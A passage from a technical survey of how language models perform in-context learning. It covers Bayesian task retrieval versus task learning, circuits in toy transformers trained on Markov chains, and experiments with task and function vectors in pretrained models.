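A Bayesian model can also handle new tasks if it treats each known task as the center of a group of similar tasks. *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (Lin and Lee, 2024) derives the behavior of an ideal model whose pretraining tasks come in such groups. The examples in the prompt change the weight of each group and shift its center toward the prompt's task. Lin and Lee call this task retrieval when re-weighting dominates and task learning when shifting dominates.

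With a single coefficient, the center of group *m* moves from $w_m$ to

$$\tilde w_m=\frac{w_m+\delta\sum_i x_iy_i}{1+\delta\sum_i x_i^2},\qquad \delta=\frac{\text{variance within a group}}{\text{variance of the noise}}$$

Suppose that two equally likely groups have centers at 1 and −1, with a variance of 0.04 within each group and a noise variance of 4, so δ is 0.01. The true coefficient is again 1.5. For simplicity, every example has an input of 1 and an output of exactly 1.5, and the inputs don't favor either group. After *k* examples, Bayes' rule gives odds of $e^{3k/(4+0.04k)}$ to 1 in favor of the group around 1. The model's estimate is the average of the two centers, weighted by these odds:

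| Examples | Weight of the group around 1 | Its center | Center of the other group | Estimated coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 68% | 1.00 | −0.98 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 95% | 1.02 | −0.90 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 1.05 | −0.77 | 1.04 |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 1.25 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 1.45 | 1.27 | 1.45 |

Over the first ten examples, almost all the improvement comes from choosing the right group. The remaining error shrinks much more slowly, as the center shifts. The center would shift sooner if the groups were wider, and if there were no variance within the groups, the estimate would stop at 1.

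This account doesn't fully explain the regression experiments. Raventós and colleagues also compared their transformer with a predictor that treated each training task as the center of a group of tasks, using the group width that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better, so it must have done more than blur the tasks it remembered.

Lin and Lee offer a theory of why a few examples sometimes make a model worse. GPT-3 scored 76.2 percent on LAMBADA, a word-prediction test, without examples, 72.5 percent with one, and 86.4 percent with several. In their theory, the drop occurs when the first examples favor the wrong group, partly because the inputs count as evidence too. They gave GPT-3.5 one English question about the color of apples with its Korean translation, followed by a similar question about bananas. The model answered the second question in Korean instead of translating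 it. Xie and colleagues had attributed the drop to the unfamiliar prompt format, and the LAMBADA scores fit either explanation.

The theory also predicts that misleading examples will first help and then harm. Lin and Lee gave GPT-4 examples of a biased form of addition and compared its answers with both ordinary and biased sums:

| Examples | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
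| Error against ordinary addition | 75.0% | 36.2% | 33.9% | 49.3% | 79.3% | 85.1% |
| Error against biased addition | 100.0% | 98.3% | 95.9% | 60.5% | 24.4% | 16.8% |

GPT-4 seems to identify addition first and adopt the bias later. However, a model that only re-weighted known tasks could produce the same curves if it had already learned the biased operation but assigned it a low probability. These answers therefore can't distinguish re-weighting from shifting, which the theory treats as separate processes.

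Lin and Lee found the same pattern with random labels. Min and colleagues had seen little harm with up to 32 demonstrations, but errors eventually rose when Lin and Lee used longer prompts with newer models, including Mistral 7B and Llama 2.

### Four circuits in a two-layer transformer

The regression experiments compare outputs, so they don't show whether recognition and learning use different parts of the network. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (April 2026) traces the circuits inside a two-layer transformer, with an attention block and an MLP in each layer.

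The researchers trained the network on Markov chains, which are random processes where the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain has ten states and a table of the probabilities of moving between them. They drew *K* tables at random and kept them fixed. Every training sequence came from one of these chains and had up to 256 states, and the network had to predict each next state. To test generalization, they used sequences from newly drawn chains.

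The network can count what happens in the sequence, or it can use the sequence to identify a chain it has memorized. In either case, it can use the frequency of each state or the frequency of each transition between neighboring states. This gives four strategies, and the researchers found a circuit for each:

| Strategy | What the circuit does |
|---|---|
| Count states | The first attention block averages over the sequence, and the first MLP turns the state frequencies into a prediction |
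| Count transitions | The first attention block copies each state to the next position, and the second finds earlier occurrences of the current state and averages what followed them |
| Recognize the chain from its states | The first attention block averages over the sequence, and the MLPs combine the result with the current state to retrieve a memorized table |
| Recognize the chain from its transitions | The network encodes each pair of neighboring states, averages the codes and uses the result to retrieve a memorized table |

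Take the sequence A B A C A B A from a chain with three states. Counting states gives four As, two Bs and one C. The ideal version of this strategy adds one to each count, so it predicts A with probability 5/10, B with 3/10 and C with 2/10. Counting transitions uses only the states that followed A, which were B twice and C once. Adding one to each of these counts gives A a probability of 1/6, B 3/6 and C 2/6. The circuit that counts transitions is a statistical version of an induction head, because it averages all the earlier continuations instead of copying one, and it works for chains the network has never seen.

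Recognizing a chain from its state frequencies resembles recognition as Pan and colleagues define it, since the order of the earlier states doesn't matter. Recognizing a chain from its transitions depends on which state follows which, so it is recognition only in the Bayesian sense.

The order in which the strategies appeared depended on the number of chains, *K*. Every network began by counting states. With fewer than about 94 chains, the network then learned to recognize each chain, first from its states and gradually from its transitions. With more chains, the network abruptly began counting transitions and could predict new chains. If *K* was not too large, further training replaced this general solution with recognition. The researchers estimate that this replacement would never happen above about 7,000 chains, based on extrapolating from how long it took. Extrapolating from the share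 of chains the network memorized gives about 5,000.

The lower threshold depends on which circuit forms first. Slowing the learning of the transition-counting circuit roughly doubled the threshold, and speeding up memorization by giving the second MLP the identity of the chain being processed raised it tenfold. At 94 chains, some networks formed the transition-counting circuit early and the rest had not formed it after 50,000 training steps, although the networks differed only in their random starting weights.

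Recognition needs less evidence than learning. With 128 known chains, an ideal predictor that recognizes the chain from its transitions comes close to its best performance after about 100 states. One that counts transitions needs about 10,000 states to perform comparably.

### How the task recognition head works

The researchers call the circuit that recognizes a chain from its transitions a task recognition head. Despite the name, it uses both attention blocks and both MLPs:

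1. The first attention block attends from each position to the one before it, so the position now holds a pair of neighboring states.
2. The first MLP converts the pair into a vector, $\lambda(s_{i-1},s_i)$.
3. The second attention block spreads its attention across the sequence and averages these vectors.
4. The second MLP combines the average with the current state and produces the probabilities of the next state.

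The last two steps are

$$\varphi_n=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda(s_{i-1},s_i),\qquad \hat\pi_n=\psi(s_n,\varphi_n)$$

where $\varphi_n$ is the average, ψ is the second MLP's operation and $\hat\pi_n$ is the prediction.

The first MLP is essential because adding a vector for each state in a pair would lose the transitions once the pairs are averaged. For example, a sequence containing the pairs A–B and C–D would have the same average as one containing A–D and C–B. A nonlinear code can give each pair its own vector, so the averages differ.

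To test this account, the researchers took a network trained on 128 chains, ran it on a sequence from one chain, and replaced the average $\varphi_n$ with the average from another chain's sequence. The network then predicted the next state from the current state of the original sequence, but used the other chain's table. This is strong causal evidence that the average carries the choice of task and that the current state arrives by a separate route. Simple classifiers could also identify the chain from the average better than they could recover the transition frequencies, at least when *K* was small enough for the size of the network.

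The recognition and learning circuits aren't fully separate. The two circuits that use transitions both need the first attention block to copy the previous state, so disabling it would damage both abilities. They differ most clearly in the second attention block, which attends to matches to the current state in one circuit and averages over everything in the other.

### Can the recognition circuit learn a new task?

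The recognition circuit can also predict chains that were not in its training data. A reduced network with only the circuit's essential parts, and no way to form an induction head, was trained on many chains. With enough of them, it predicted new chains about as well as an ideal transition counter. For this to work, the average has to encode the transition frequencies themselves, and the second MLP has to decode them.

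This is harder than using an induction head, which can look up the relevant transitions in the sequence as needed. Ten states form 100 possible pairs, and the reduced network generalized this well only if the average had at least about 100 entries. It also needed diverse training data and a sufficiently powerful second MLP. With few training chains, the network memorized them even when the average was large enough to hold every transition frequency.

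The researchers then forced the full transformer's second attention block to average over the whole sequence, so it could no longer form an induction head. With vectors of about 100 entries, it again went through both memorizing and generalizing phases.

A language model can average the codes of the examples either to identify a memorized task or to summarize a new one, so finding a circuit that does this averaging wouldn't establish that the model is recognizing a known task. To tell which it is doing, researchers would have to test it on tasks that were not in training or determine what the average contains.

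### Scoring both abilities during pretraining

In real language models, researchers have so far tracked the two abilities through accuracy. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2024), Wang and colleagues tested checkpoints, or versions saved during training, of models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. The models included six sizes of Pythia, MiniCPM-2B, OLMo-7B and three other 7-billion-parameter models. For each model, the researchers usually tested 16 evenly spaced checkpoints plus the final one.

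At each checkpoint, they measured recognition by accuracy with random labels and learning by accuracy with abstract ones, usually symbols. They used Pan and colleagues' 16 datasets, with 16 demonstrations per prompt. They say that the two abilities compete between two checkpoints if one score rises and the other falls, each by more than 1 percentage point. The intensity of the competition is

$$\frac{\text{size of the fall}}{\text{size of the rise}}$$

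If recognition gains 4 points while learning loses 2, the intensity is 0.5. If recognition gains 2 and learning loses 4, it is 2.

By this measure, Pythia 6.9B and OLMo-7B showed competition in 37.5 percent of the intervals between checkpoints, and MiniCPM-2B in 56.25 percent. Across models, average competition intensity correlated at −0.591 with the final model's accuracy on correctly labeled demonstrations. Among the Pythia models, intensity generally fell as size increased. Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models have room to develop the two abilities with less interference.

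They then combined the checkpoint with the highest random-label accuracy (the recognition checkpoint) and the one with the highest abstract-label accuracy (the learning checkpoint). They gave the recognition checkpoint a prompt with random labels and the learning checkpoint a prompt with abstract labels, then averaged the two predictions, weighting each checkpoint by how far its accuracy exceeded chance. If the recognition checkpoint is 10 points above chance and the learning checkpoint is 5 points above, their weights are two-thirds and one-third.

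Two checkpoints of Pythia 1B combined in this way averaged 56.25 percent accuracy. Pythia 1B alone scored 44.55 percent with ordinary demonstrations, and Pythia 12B scored 51.74 percent. But combining two randomly chosen checkpoints of Pythia 1B gave 52.66 percent. Choosing the best checkpoints added less than 4 of the nearly 12 points gained, and adjusting their weights added 0.09. So most of the improvement came from combining two predictions, not from finding the best recognizer and the best learner.

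### Is it really competition?

The reported rates of competition are hard to distinguish from chance. If the two scores varied independently and each was as likely to rise as to fall, they would move in opposite directions in half the intervals. Requiring both to change by more than 1 point would lower that figure. The rate also depends on how many checkpoints the researchers use:

| Model | 8 checkpoints | 16 checkpoints | 32 checkpoints |
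|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | 12.5% | 37.5% | 53.1% |
| OLMo-7B | 50.0% | 37.5% | 43.8% |
| MiniCPM-2B | 62.5% | 56.3% | 37.5% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the number of checkpoints doesn't affect their findings. Some intervals do meet their definition in every case, but changing the number of checkpoints more than quadruples the rate for Pythia and lowers it for MiniCPM. Changing the abstract labels from symbols to numbers also halves Pythia's rate, from 37.5 to 18.75 percent.

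The correlation with final accuracy is weak evidence too. With 11 models at most, a correlation of −0.591 falls just short of the usual 5 percent standard for statistical significance. Larger models also tend to be more accurate and, at least in the Pythia family, to show less intense competition, so size could explain the correlation.

The problems with random and abstract labels also affect these scores. If a model becomes better at following input-label pairs between two checkpoints, its accuracy with abstract labels will rise, but its accuracy with random labels may fall. It would then look as if learning had suppressed recognition, even if the model recognizes the task as well as before.

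Lin and Lee's theory predicts that this interference will grow with the number of demonstrations. For Pythia 6.9B, the rate of competition rose from 18.75 percent with 4 demonstrations to 25 percent with 8 and 37.5 percent with 16. MiniCPM's rate fell before it rose, so the evidence is mixed. Testing every checkpoint without demonstrations as well would show whether the model's existing knowledge of the task had declined.

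To reach high accuracy with abstract labels, a model may still only need to learn new names for classes it already knows. Wang and colleagues use minimal templates, which separate each input from its label with just a line break, so their random-label prompts avoid the earlier problem of naming the task. The label words can still reveal the task, however.

### What carries over from toy models?

The small transformers show that ordinary training can produce both recognition and learning, that the variety of training tasks affects which one a network develops, and that a general ability can appear and later fade. Their thresholds don't carry over to language models, since even among toy models the threshold changed with network size, task difficulty and training settings. In the regression experiments, going from 8 to 32 coefficients raised it roughly fourfold. Raventós and colleagues also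 point out that it isn't clear how to divide a body of text into tasks, let alone count them.

Language models have partial matches for the circuits. They have induction heads, and the lookup that Gao and Gao traced for invented labels resembles the transition counter because both match the current item with earlier ones and retrieve what followed. The evidence for a task recognition head is weaker. According to *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, nobody has yet found a circuit in a large language model that retrieves tasks in this way.

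The parallel circuit that Bakalova and colleagues tested in Gemma 2 is close to the toy circuit, since it combines each input with its output and then pools the results at the final position. But for some tasks, Gemma also needed links between demonstrations. The toy circuit encodes each pair from two neighboring states, without such links.

The sharp line between known and new tasks is the hardest part of the toy results to apply to language models. The toy tasks are independent, so learning one Markov chain's transition table doesn't help with another's. Language tasks share many parts, and a model that was never trained on a particular labeling rule may already have learned every concept in it. The toy networks also trained on all their tasks about equally often, whereas some language tasks are far more common than others. A language model could therefore have memorized sentiment classification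 while still having to learn rarer tasks from the examples. The two abilities might not appear in the same order for every task.

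## Does a task vector hold a recognized task or a learned mapping?

In the toy networks trained on Markov chains, replacing one averaged vector made the network switch to another chain's table. Researchers have done something similar in language models since 2023, without knowing the whole circuit. They take a task vector from a run with demonstrations and insert it into a run without any. If the model then does the task, the vector must have supplied what the demonstrations would have. The insertion could succeed whether the vector holds a pointer to a task the model already knows or a mapping it has just worked out.

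### Copying a hidden state

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, proposed that in-context learning has two stages:

$$\theta=\mathcal A(S),\qquad \text{output}=f(x;\theta)$$

In the early layers, the model computes a vector θ from the demonstrations *S*. In the later layers, it applies θ to the query *x* without using the demonstrations again. An ordinary run doesn't keep these stages apart, because the final token can pick up information about the query early on and can attend to the demonstrations throughout. Hendel and colleagues separated them as follows:

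1. They gave the model demonstrations followed by a dummy query, such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →".
2. They saved the hidden state of the final arrow at a middle layer.
3. They gave the model only the real query, "Corn →".
4. They overwrote the arrow's hidden state at the same layer with the saved one and let the remaining layers run.

If the model answers "Yellow", the vector can't have contained anything about corn, and the later layers had no demonstrations to consult.

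The experiments covered 18 tasks with one-token answers, including giving the next letter of the alphabet, translating, forming plurals, and naming antonyms and capitals. The seven models were GPT-J and versions of LLaMA and Pythia, with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. Given the vector instead of demonstrations, the models kept about 80 to 90 percent of the accuracy they had with demonstrations. Without either, they reached only 10 to 20 percent. The researchers tried each layer on separate queries and chose the best, which was a similar middle layer in all three sizes of LLaMA.

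The researchers also tested what happens when the vector conflicts with the prompt. They gave the model demonstrations of one task and inserted the vector for another task with the same kind of input.

| Demonstrations | Inserted vector | Accuracy on the demonstrated task, no vector | Accuracy on the vector's task, vector inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | Uppercase | 92% | 77% |
| Last item of a list | First item | 95% | 78% |
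| Past tense | Gerund ("going") | 96% | 95% |

The later layers could still attend to the demonstrations, but the model mostly followed the vector. This agrees with the masking experiments, in which models could still translate when the examples were masked from about the middle layers on. But all six tasks are familiar, so the test shows which of two known tasks prevails and provides little evidence about new mappings.

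### Adding up attention heads

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) first averaged the last token's hidden state over many antonym prompts and added the average to the hidden state of a query with no examples. When they did this at layer 12 of GPT-J, the model produced the right antonym 24.3 percent of the time. To get a stronger effect, they looked for the attention heads that carry information about the task.

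They scored each head with the test that Yin and Steinhardt later adopted, which replaces the head's output in a shuffled prompt with its average from correctly labeled ones:

$$\text{effect}=p(\text{right answer}\mid\text{shuffled, head replaced})-p(\text{right answer}\mid\text{shuffled})$$

If replacing the head raises the right antonym's probability after shuffled examples from 0.10 to 0.16, the effect is 0.06. The researchers averaged this effect over tasks and kept the heads with the largest averages, 10 of GPT-J's 448 and 100 of Llama 2 70B's 5,120. A task's function vector is the sum of these heads' average outputs for that task. They added it to the final token's hidden state about a third of the way through the network.

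The table gives average accuracy on six tasks: antonyms, capitalization, capitals, English to French, past tense and plurals.

| Model | Layer | Shuffled examples, without → with vector | No examples, without → with vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 9 of 28 | 39.1% → 90.8% | 5.5% → 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 15 of 44 | 32.5% → 90.7% | 6.7% → 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 26 of 80 | 52.3% → 96.5% | 8.2% → 83.8% |

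These figures cover only queries that the model answers correctly with ten ordinary demonstrations, so they measure how much of the model's ability the vector recovers. GPT-J recovers 33 points more with shuffled examples than without them, so the examples must still provide something the vector lacks, perhaps the format or the kind of answer expected.

The vector also works in prompts that aren't laid out as examples. GPT-J completed sentences of the form 'The word "x", means' with an antonym 1.5 percent of the time without the vector, and 55.2 percent of the time when Todd and colleagues added the antonym vector.

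### The case for recognition

A vector produced from ten examples of countries and their capitals helps the model name the capital of another country. The model must get that capital from its weights, since the examples don't include it. Todd and colleagues accordingly describe a function vector as triggering a procedure that the model then carries out. The vector's effect drops sharply when they add it in late layers, as expected if the remaining layers have to carry out that procedure.

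The logit lens gives a similar impression. When Hendel and colleagues applied it to LLaMA 13B's vectors, the top words for French-to-English translation included "English", and those for capitals included "capital", "cities", "Paris" and "Madrid". Some of these words name the task and others are possible answers. Todd and colleagues couldn't reconstruct a working function vector from its output vocabulary, so the answers alone aren't enough to make one work. But *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025), which trains vectors directly instead of extracting them from a run of the model, reports that the overlap between two tasks' possible answers limits how well a vector for one works on the other.

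A function vector must also contain more than Pan and colleagues' definition of recognition covers. If a head passed on only that the inputs are countries and the outputs are cities, it could get that just as well from shuffled examples, so replacing its output with the average from correct examples should make little difference. The selected heads therefore carry something that depends on how inputs and outputs are paired. As with capitals in Gemma 2, this is still recognition in the Bayesian sense.

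The choice of tasks limits this argument. A vector for capitals works because the model's weights already contain the capitals. Familiar tasks like this one show that many insertions can work when the vector only identifies an ability the model already has, but they don't test whether a vector could also hold a new rule.

### Vectors from recognition heads and learning heads

Yang and colleagues made separate task vectors from their two groups of heads. They took the outputs of the top 3 percent of heads in each group at the final token, summed them across prompts, and added the result to the hidden states of queries without demonstrations. In classification, vectors from the recognition heads consistently raised accuracy to about the level reached with demonstrations. Vectors from the learning heads had a weaker effect.

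The recognition heads promote the permitted labels without choosing between them, so the model's weights must already contain the mapping that tells praise from complaint in a review shown without examples. The vector only has to make both labels more likely than unrelated words, which takes less information than identifying the task.

The weaker result for learning heads may come partly from averaging their outputs over queries to build the vector. In the earlier three-entry example, where the first two entries stand for "positive" and "negative", a learning head might add (0.6, −0.6, 1) for a favorable review and (−0.6, 0.6, 1) for an unfavorable one. With equal numbers of both, the average is (0, 0, 1), which no longer distinguishes the reviews. A recognition head that adds (2, 2, 0) each time keeps its full effect. Because averaging favors whatever stays constant from query to query,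 a poor result for a learning-head vector doesn't show that these heads matter less when the model processes an actual query.

The ranking reversed when Yang and colleagues asked models to write a positive or negative film review within 30 words. Another language model rated the reviews from 0 to 10 for sentiment and coherence, and vectors from the learning heads raised the ratings significantly more than vectors from recognition heads or random heads. The researchers explain that an open-ended review isn't limited to a small set of words that a vector could promote, so success depends more on the mapping from request to text.

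This is good evidence that the useful heads differ between tasks, but weaker evidence that the vector held a learned mapping. The instruction already specified what to write and which sentiment to express, and a pretrained model can write a favorable review. The vector may have only made the model better at a familiar task, for instance by bringing its style closer to the example reviews, which GPT had generated. To test whether the vector can carry a new mapping, the examples could change what the request means, for instance by answering requests for a "positive" review with complaints.

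### How function vector heads develop

Yin and Steinhardt found that removing function vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads did. If function vector heads mainly carry the identity of known tasks, they should become more useful as the model learns more tasks. Yin and Steinhardt also traced both kinds of head through pretraining, comparing eight checkpoints in each of seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

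Strong induction heads appeared at about training step 1,000 of 143,000. Function vector heads appeared at about step 16,000, and their scores kept rising until the end of training. Many of the heads that became strong function vector heads started as induction heads. Their induction scores, measured on repeated random tokens, once matched those of the specialized induction heads, but later fell while their function vector scores rose. No heads were observed changing in the other direction.

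Yin and Steinhardt suggest that a function vector head first learns induction, copying what followed an earlier token, and later learns a more abstract operation that works better. This doesn't explain why some function vector heads never had high induction scores. Alternatively, a head might combine induction with other operations, so that its induction score falls as its attention spreads across them. In that case, function vector heads with low induction scores should matter less, but removing them still hurt performance considerably. Yin and Steinhardt propose removing induction heads during training to see whether function vector heads still develop.

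The late rise in function vector scores has another possible cause. A head can raise the probability of the right answer only if the rest of the network has learned that answer. Before a model has learned many capitals, even a perfect signal for "name the capital" would barely raise the probability of the right one. A head could therefore carry the task long before its score rises. That wouldn't explain why its induction score falls, so the heads themselves probably do change.

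### Is a task vector like a single demonstration?

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, conjecture that an inserted vector acts as a single demonstration that blends the original ones. This account doesn't depend on the model's knowledge of the task. They derive a limit from the conjecture in a simplified transformer with linear attention.

Let each input and output be a vector. After one demonstration with input *x*₁ and output *y*₁, the simplified model answers a query *q* with

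$$Wq,\qquad W=y_1x_1^\top$$

With several separate demonstrations, *W* is the sum of such products, one for each pair. A task vector gives the model only one blended input and one blended output, so *W* is a single product. It therefore has rank one, meaning all its outputs are multiples of the same vector.

Suppose the task is to swap the case of a letter, with the demonstrations "a → A" and "A → a". Let "a" be (1, 0) and "A" be (0, 1). Two separate demonstrations give

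$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

which turns (1, 0) into (0, 1) and back again, as it should. If the two demonstrations are added together first, the blended input and the blended output are both (1, 1), so

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

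Now either letter produces (1, 1), so "a" and "A" are tied. Dong and colleagues prove that no choice of weights gives an exact swap unless the two vectors, *x* and *y*, are equal or opposite. Both outputs must be multiples of one vector, so *y* = *cx* for some number *c*. Swapping twice must return the original, so *c*² = 1, and *c* is either 1 or −1.

They then tried such two-way tasks on Llama 7B with ten demonstrations. Each prompt mixed examples in both directions.

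| Task | Vector, one direction | Vector, the other direction | Ordinary demonstrations, both directions mixed | Vector, both directions mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase and uppercase | 91% | 99% | 100% | 55% |
| English and Italian | 78% | 74% | 70% | 47% |
| Present and gerund | 95% | 97% | 80% | 41% |
| Singular and plural | 78% | 89% | 76% | 51% |

In the letter task, the vector usually produced the right letter, but about half the time it was in the wrong case. Copying and antonyms were exceptions, with accuracies of 98 and 73 percent. The researchers connect these exceptions with the two cases a rank-one matrix can handle, where the vectors are equal or opposite.

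The rank-one argument can't fully explain the failures. If all of *W*'s outputs are multiples of one vector, it can rank at most two different answers first, one for positive multiples and one for negative. Such a matrix couldn't even capitalize the alphabet, which the inserted vector did with 91 percent accuracy. Llama must get the letter's identity from the query by some other route, and the vector only has to indicate what to do with the letter.

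Alternatively, the vector may have contained only one of the two directions. The prompt it came from had to end in a query, and if that query was "b", the model may already have selected "uppercase" by the middle layers. The vector would then be right for lowercase queries and wrong for uppercase ones. In all four tasks in the table, the vector's accuracy on the mixed version is roughly half its accuracy in a single direction. Antonyms don't have this problem, because "give the opposite" is the same instruction both ways. Sorting the errors by the final query of the source prompt would test this explanation.

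Either way, these tasks don't test whether a vector can encode a new mapping, because the model can already do each one in both directions. They show that a vector can fail on a combination of familiar tasks that the model can do when given demonstrations.

A task vector is also only loosely comparable to a single demonstration. In the linear network, an inserted vector performed about as well as one example. In Llama 13B, vectors taken from ten-example prompts did much better than one ordinary example on grammatical tasks (85 against 56 percent) and about equally well on factual ones (69 against 70 percent). A blend of ten examples may be more informative than one, but if that explains the gap, the comparison predicts little about how well a vector will do.

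Dong and colleagues also inserted a vector at every arrow in a prompt that already contained examples. The extra vectors helped a little, but much of the difficulty remained. With four examples of the two-way tasks, Llama 13B's accuracy rose from 67.2 percent to 70.4 percent with one vector and 72.5 percent with one at every arrow.

### Tasks that one vector doesn't capture

In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) repeated Hendel and colleagues' method on the newer models Gemma 3 (4 to 27 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (4 to 14 billion). The method still worked best at middle layers. On 12 of 14 simple tasks, vectors from prompts with more examples restored more accuracy, which rose roughly as the model's own accuracy did.

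The other two tasks were counting the colors or the fruits in a list of three words. Even with 32 examples, the vector recovered less than half of the accuracy that the Gemma models reached with the examples present, and the Qwen3 models had the same difficulty. Counting colors is hardly new to these models, so a failed insertion doesn't imply that the mapping was new. Li and colleagues suggest that counting requires the model to keep track of intermediate results, which it may not condense into a single hidden state. Alternatively, the vector may contain the task but fail to restart the necessary steps when inserted at one layer.

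Task vectors also fell short on tasks with several outputs. When the model had to apply one operation to the first word and another to the next, the vector from the final colon usually restored only the first operation. Information about later operations appeared at the commas between the answers. But inserting vectors at the commas alone didn't restore the whole task either, so the researchers think the task information is spread across the colon and the commas. Results were better in some cases when the task applied the same operation throughout.

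Li and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to identify the task from the hidden states of formatting tokens, such as "Q" and the line breaks. After the first complete example in the prompt, the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate, even among tasks with a shared vocabulary. But although these hidden states could be used to identify the task, those from most of the tokens couldn't make the model do it when inserted at the same token in a prompt without examples. Usually only the hidden state of the colon just before the answer could.

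### Could a vector carry a new mapping?

A vector is large enough to hold a learned mapping. Picking one of 1,000 known tasks takes about 10 bits, and specifying an arbitrary one-to-one matching of 20 words with 20 answers takes about 61. A hidden state in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 entries. *Prompt Compression via Activation Aggregation* (2026) trained a single vector of that size to make the model do several tasks, with no measurable loss for up to nine tasks. This result makes capacity an unlikely explanation for the failures on counting and two-way tasks. It doesn't show that a model writes new mappings into its hidden states, because training can find vectors that the model would never produce from demonstrations.

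Experiments on small transformers provide some evidence that task vectors hold a learned mapping. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that networks trained from scratch on linear regression form vectors that can replace the examples. Such a vector has to convey the task's coefficients, and the ones that form in ordinary training are noisy. The paper proposes a training method that encourages the network to form better ones.

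Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) compare known and new tasks most directly, in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*. They trained small transformers on Markov chains, linear regression and rolls of biased dice. Three main tasks made up 90 percent of the training sequences, and a varying number of rarer tasks shared the rest. They defined a main task's vector as the average hidden state for that task minus the overall average, measured once the sequence is long enough for the hidden state to settle.

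In networks trained on only three tasks, the hidden state on a shorter sequence was close to a weighted average of these vectors, plus a part for the current token. The weights closely followed the probabilities Bayes' rule gives the tasks, and changing them moved the network's predictions toward the corresponding mixture. These networks therefore use task vectors to recognize tasks in the Bayesian sense. For example, if the evidence favors one die over another by three to one, the hidden state contains about three-quarters of the first die's task vector and a quarter of the second's.

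The network handled new tasks differently when it had trained on many rarer ones. The hidden states for these new tasks lay almost at right angles to the directions of the main task vectors. Yan and colleagues removed those directions from the middle layers, then separately removed other directions they had chosen for their effect on the rarer tasks. The table shows how much performance each removal took away, as a percentage of what the network had gained from the context.

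| Training data | Main-task directions removed: main tasks | Main-task directions removed: new tasks | Other directions removed: main tasks | Other directions removed: new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Markov chains | 132% | 13% | 2% | 100% |
| Regression | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% |

Removing random directions did only 2 to 3 percent damage to new tasks. So these networks use different parts of the same hidden state for known and new tasks. The part needed for new tasks encodes statistics of the sequence, such as how often each face of the die has come up.

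A "task vector" in this study is an average for a known task, so it covers recognition by definition. Hendel and colleagues copy the whole hidden state, which would also include the directions for new tasks, so copying it might transfer a new task. Removing these directions shows that they are necessary for new tasks, but not that they would be enough in a run without the earlier sequence.

In 12 pretrained models with up to 8 billion parameters, Yan and colleagues compared ordinary word tasks with versions that altered the input or answer unnaturally. As the number of examples grew, hidden states for the ordinary tasks moved toward the matching task vector, while those for the altered tasks stayed nearly at right angles to every task vector. Gemma 3 4B was an exception. The researchers didn't intervene on the hidden states in these models, and unrelated directions in a space of thousands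 of dimensions are nearly at right angles anyway. The result is therefore better evidence that the models don't represent the altered tasks along these task vectors than of where they do represent them.

The summed outputs of the nine heads from the altered sums are essentially a function vector for the extra step, though adding one is a familiar operation. For the string-length rule, even the hidden states of several label words recovered only part of the benefit of demonstrations, so a model may not store a whole rule in any single place.

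With invented labels, the model may not need a task vector, because it can look up the right pairing at the label words when it processes the query. A vector taken after a dummy query would then contain the answer to that query, "foo" or "bar". Using that vector for another review would give the right label only if both reviews belonged to the same class.

### What an observer can infer

Suppose a researcher has collected task vectors for many known tasks and finds that a model's hidden state closely resembles the one for translation. Li and colleagues found that at most token positions, the hidden state identifies the task but cannot start it. A close match at the token just before an answer is a better sign that the model is about to translate. To confirm this, the researcher could remove the matching part of the hidden state and check whether the translation fails, or insert it elsewhere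 and check whether translation begins.

If the vector passes these tests, it can predict the next answer better than the visible demonstrations do, as in the conflict experiment. But it may cover only the next step. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the vector for antonyms alone was similar to the vector for antonyms followed by something else, and both supported the same first answer. A match also doesn't show whether the model needed the pairing of inputs and answers to identify the task. And if the vector only promotes "positive" and "negative", an observer can't tell from it which word the model will use for praise.

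Finding no known task vector is much weaker evidence. The collection may lack the right task, or the observer may have looked at the wrong layer or token. The model may be counting, or doing something else it already does well but doesn't condense into one state. It may also be using directions the known vectors don't cover to follow a new rule.

The method can also fail in one model and work in others. When Yin and Steinhardt added function vectors to prompts with shuffled labels, most of the 12 models they tested recovered most of their normal accuracy, but Pythia 2.8B did not. It could still do tasks from ordinary demonstrations, so someone relying on function vectors would have missed that ability.
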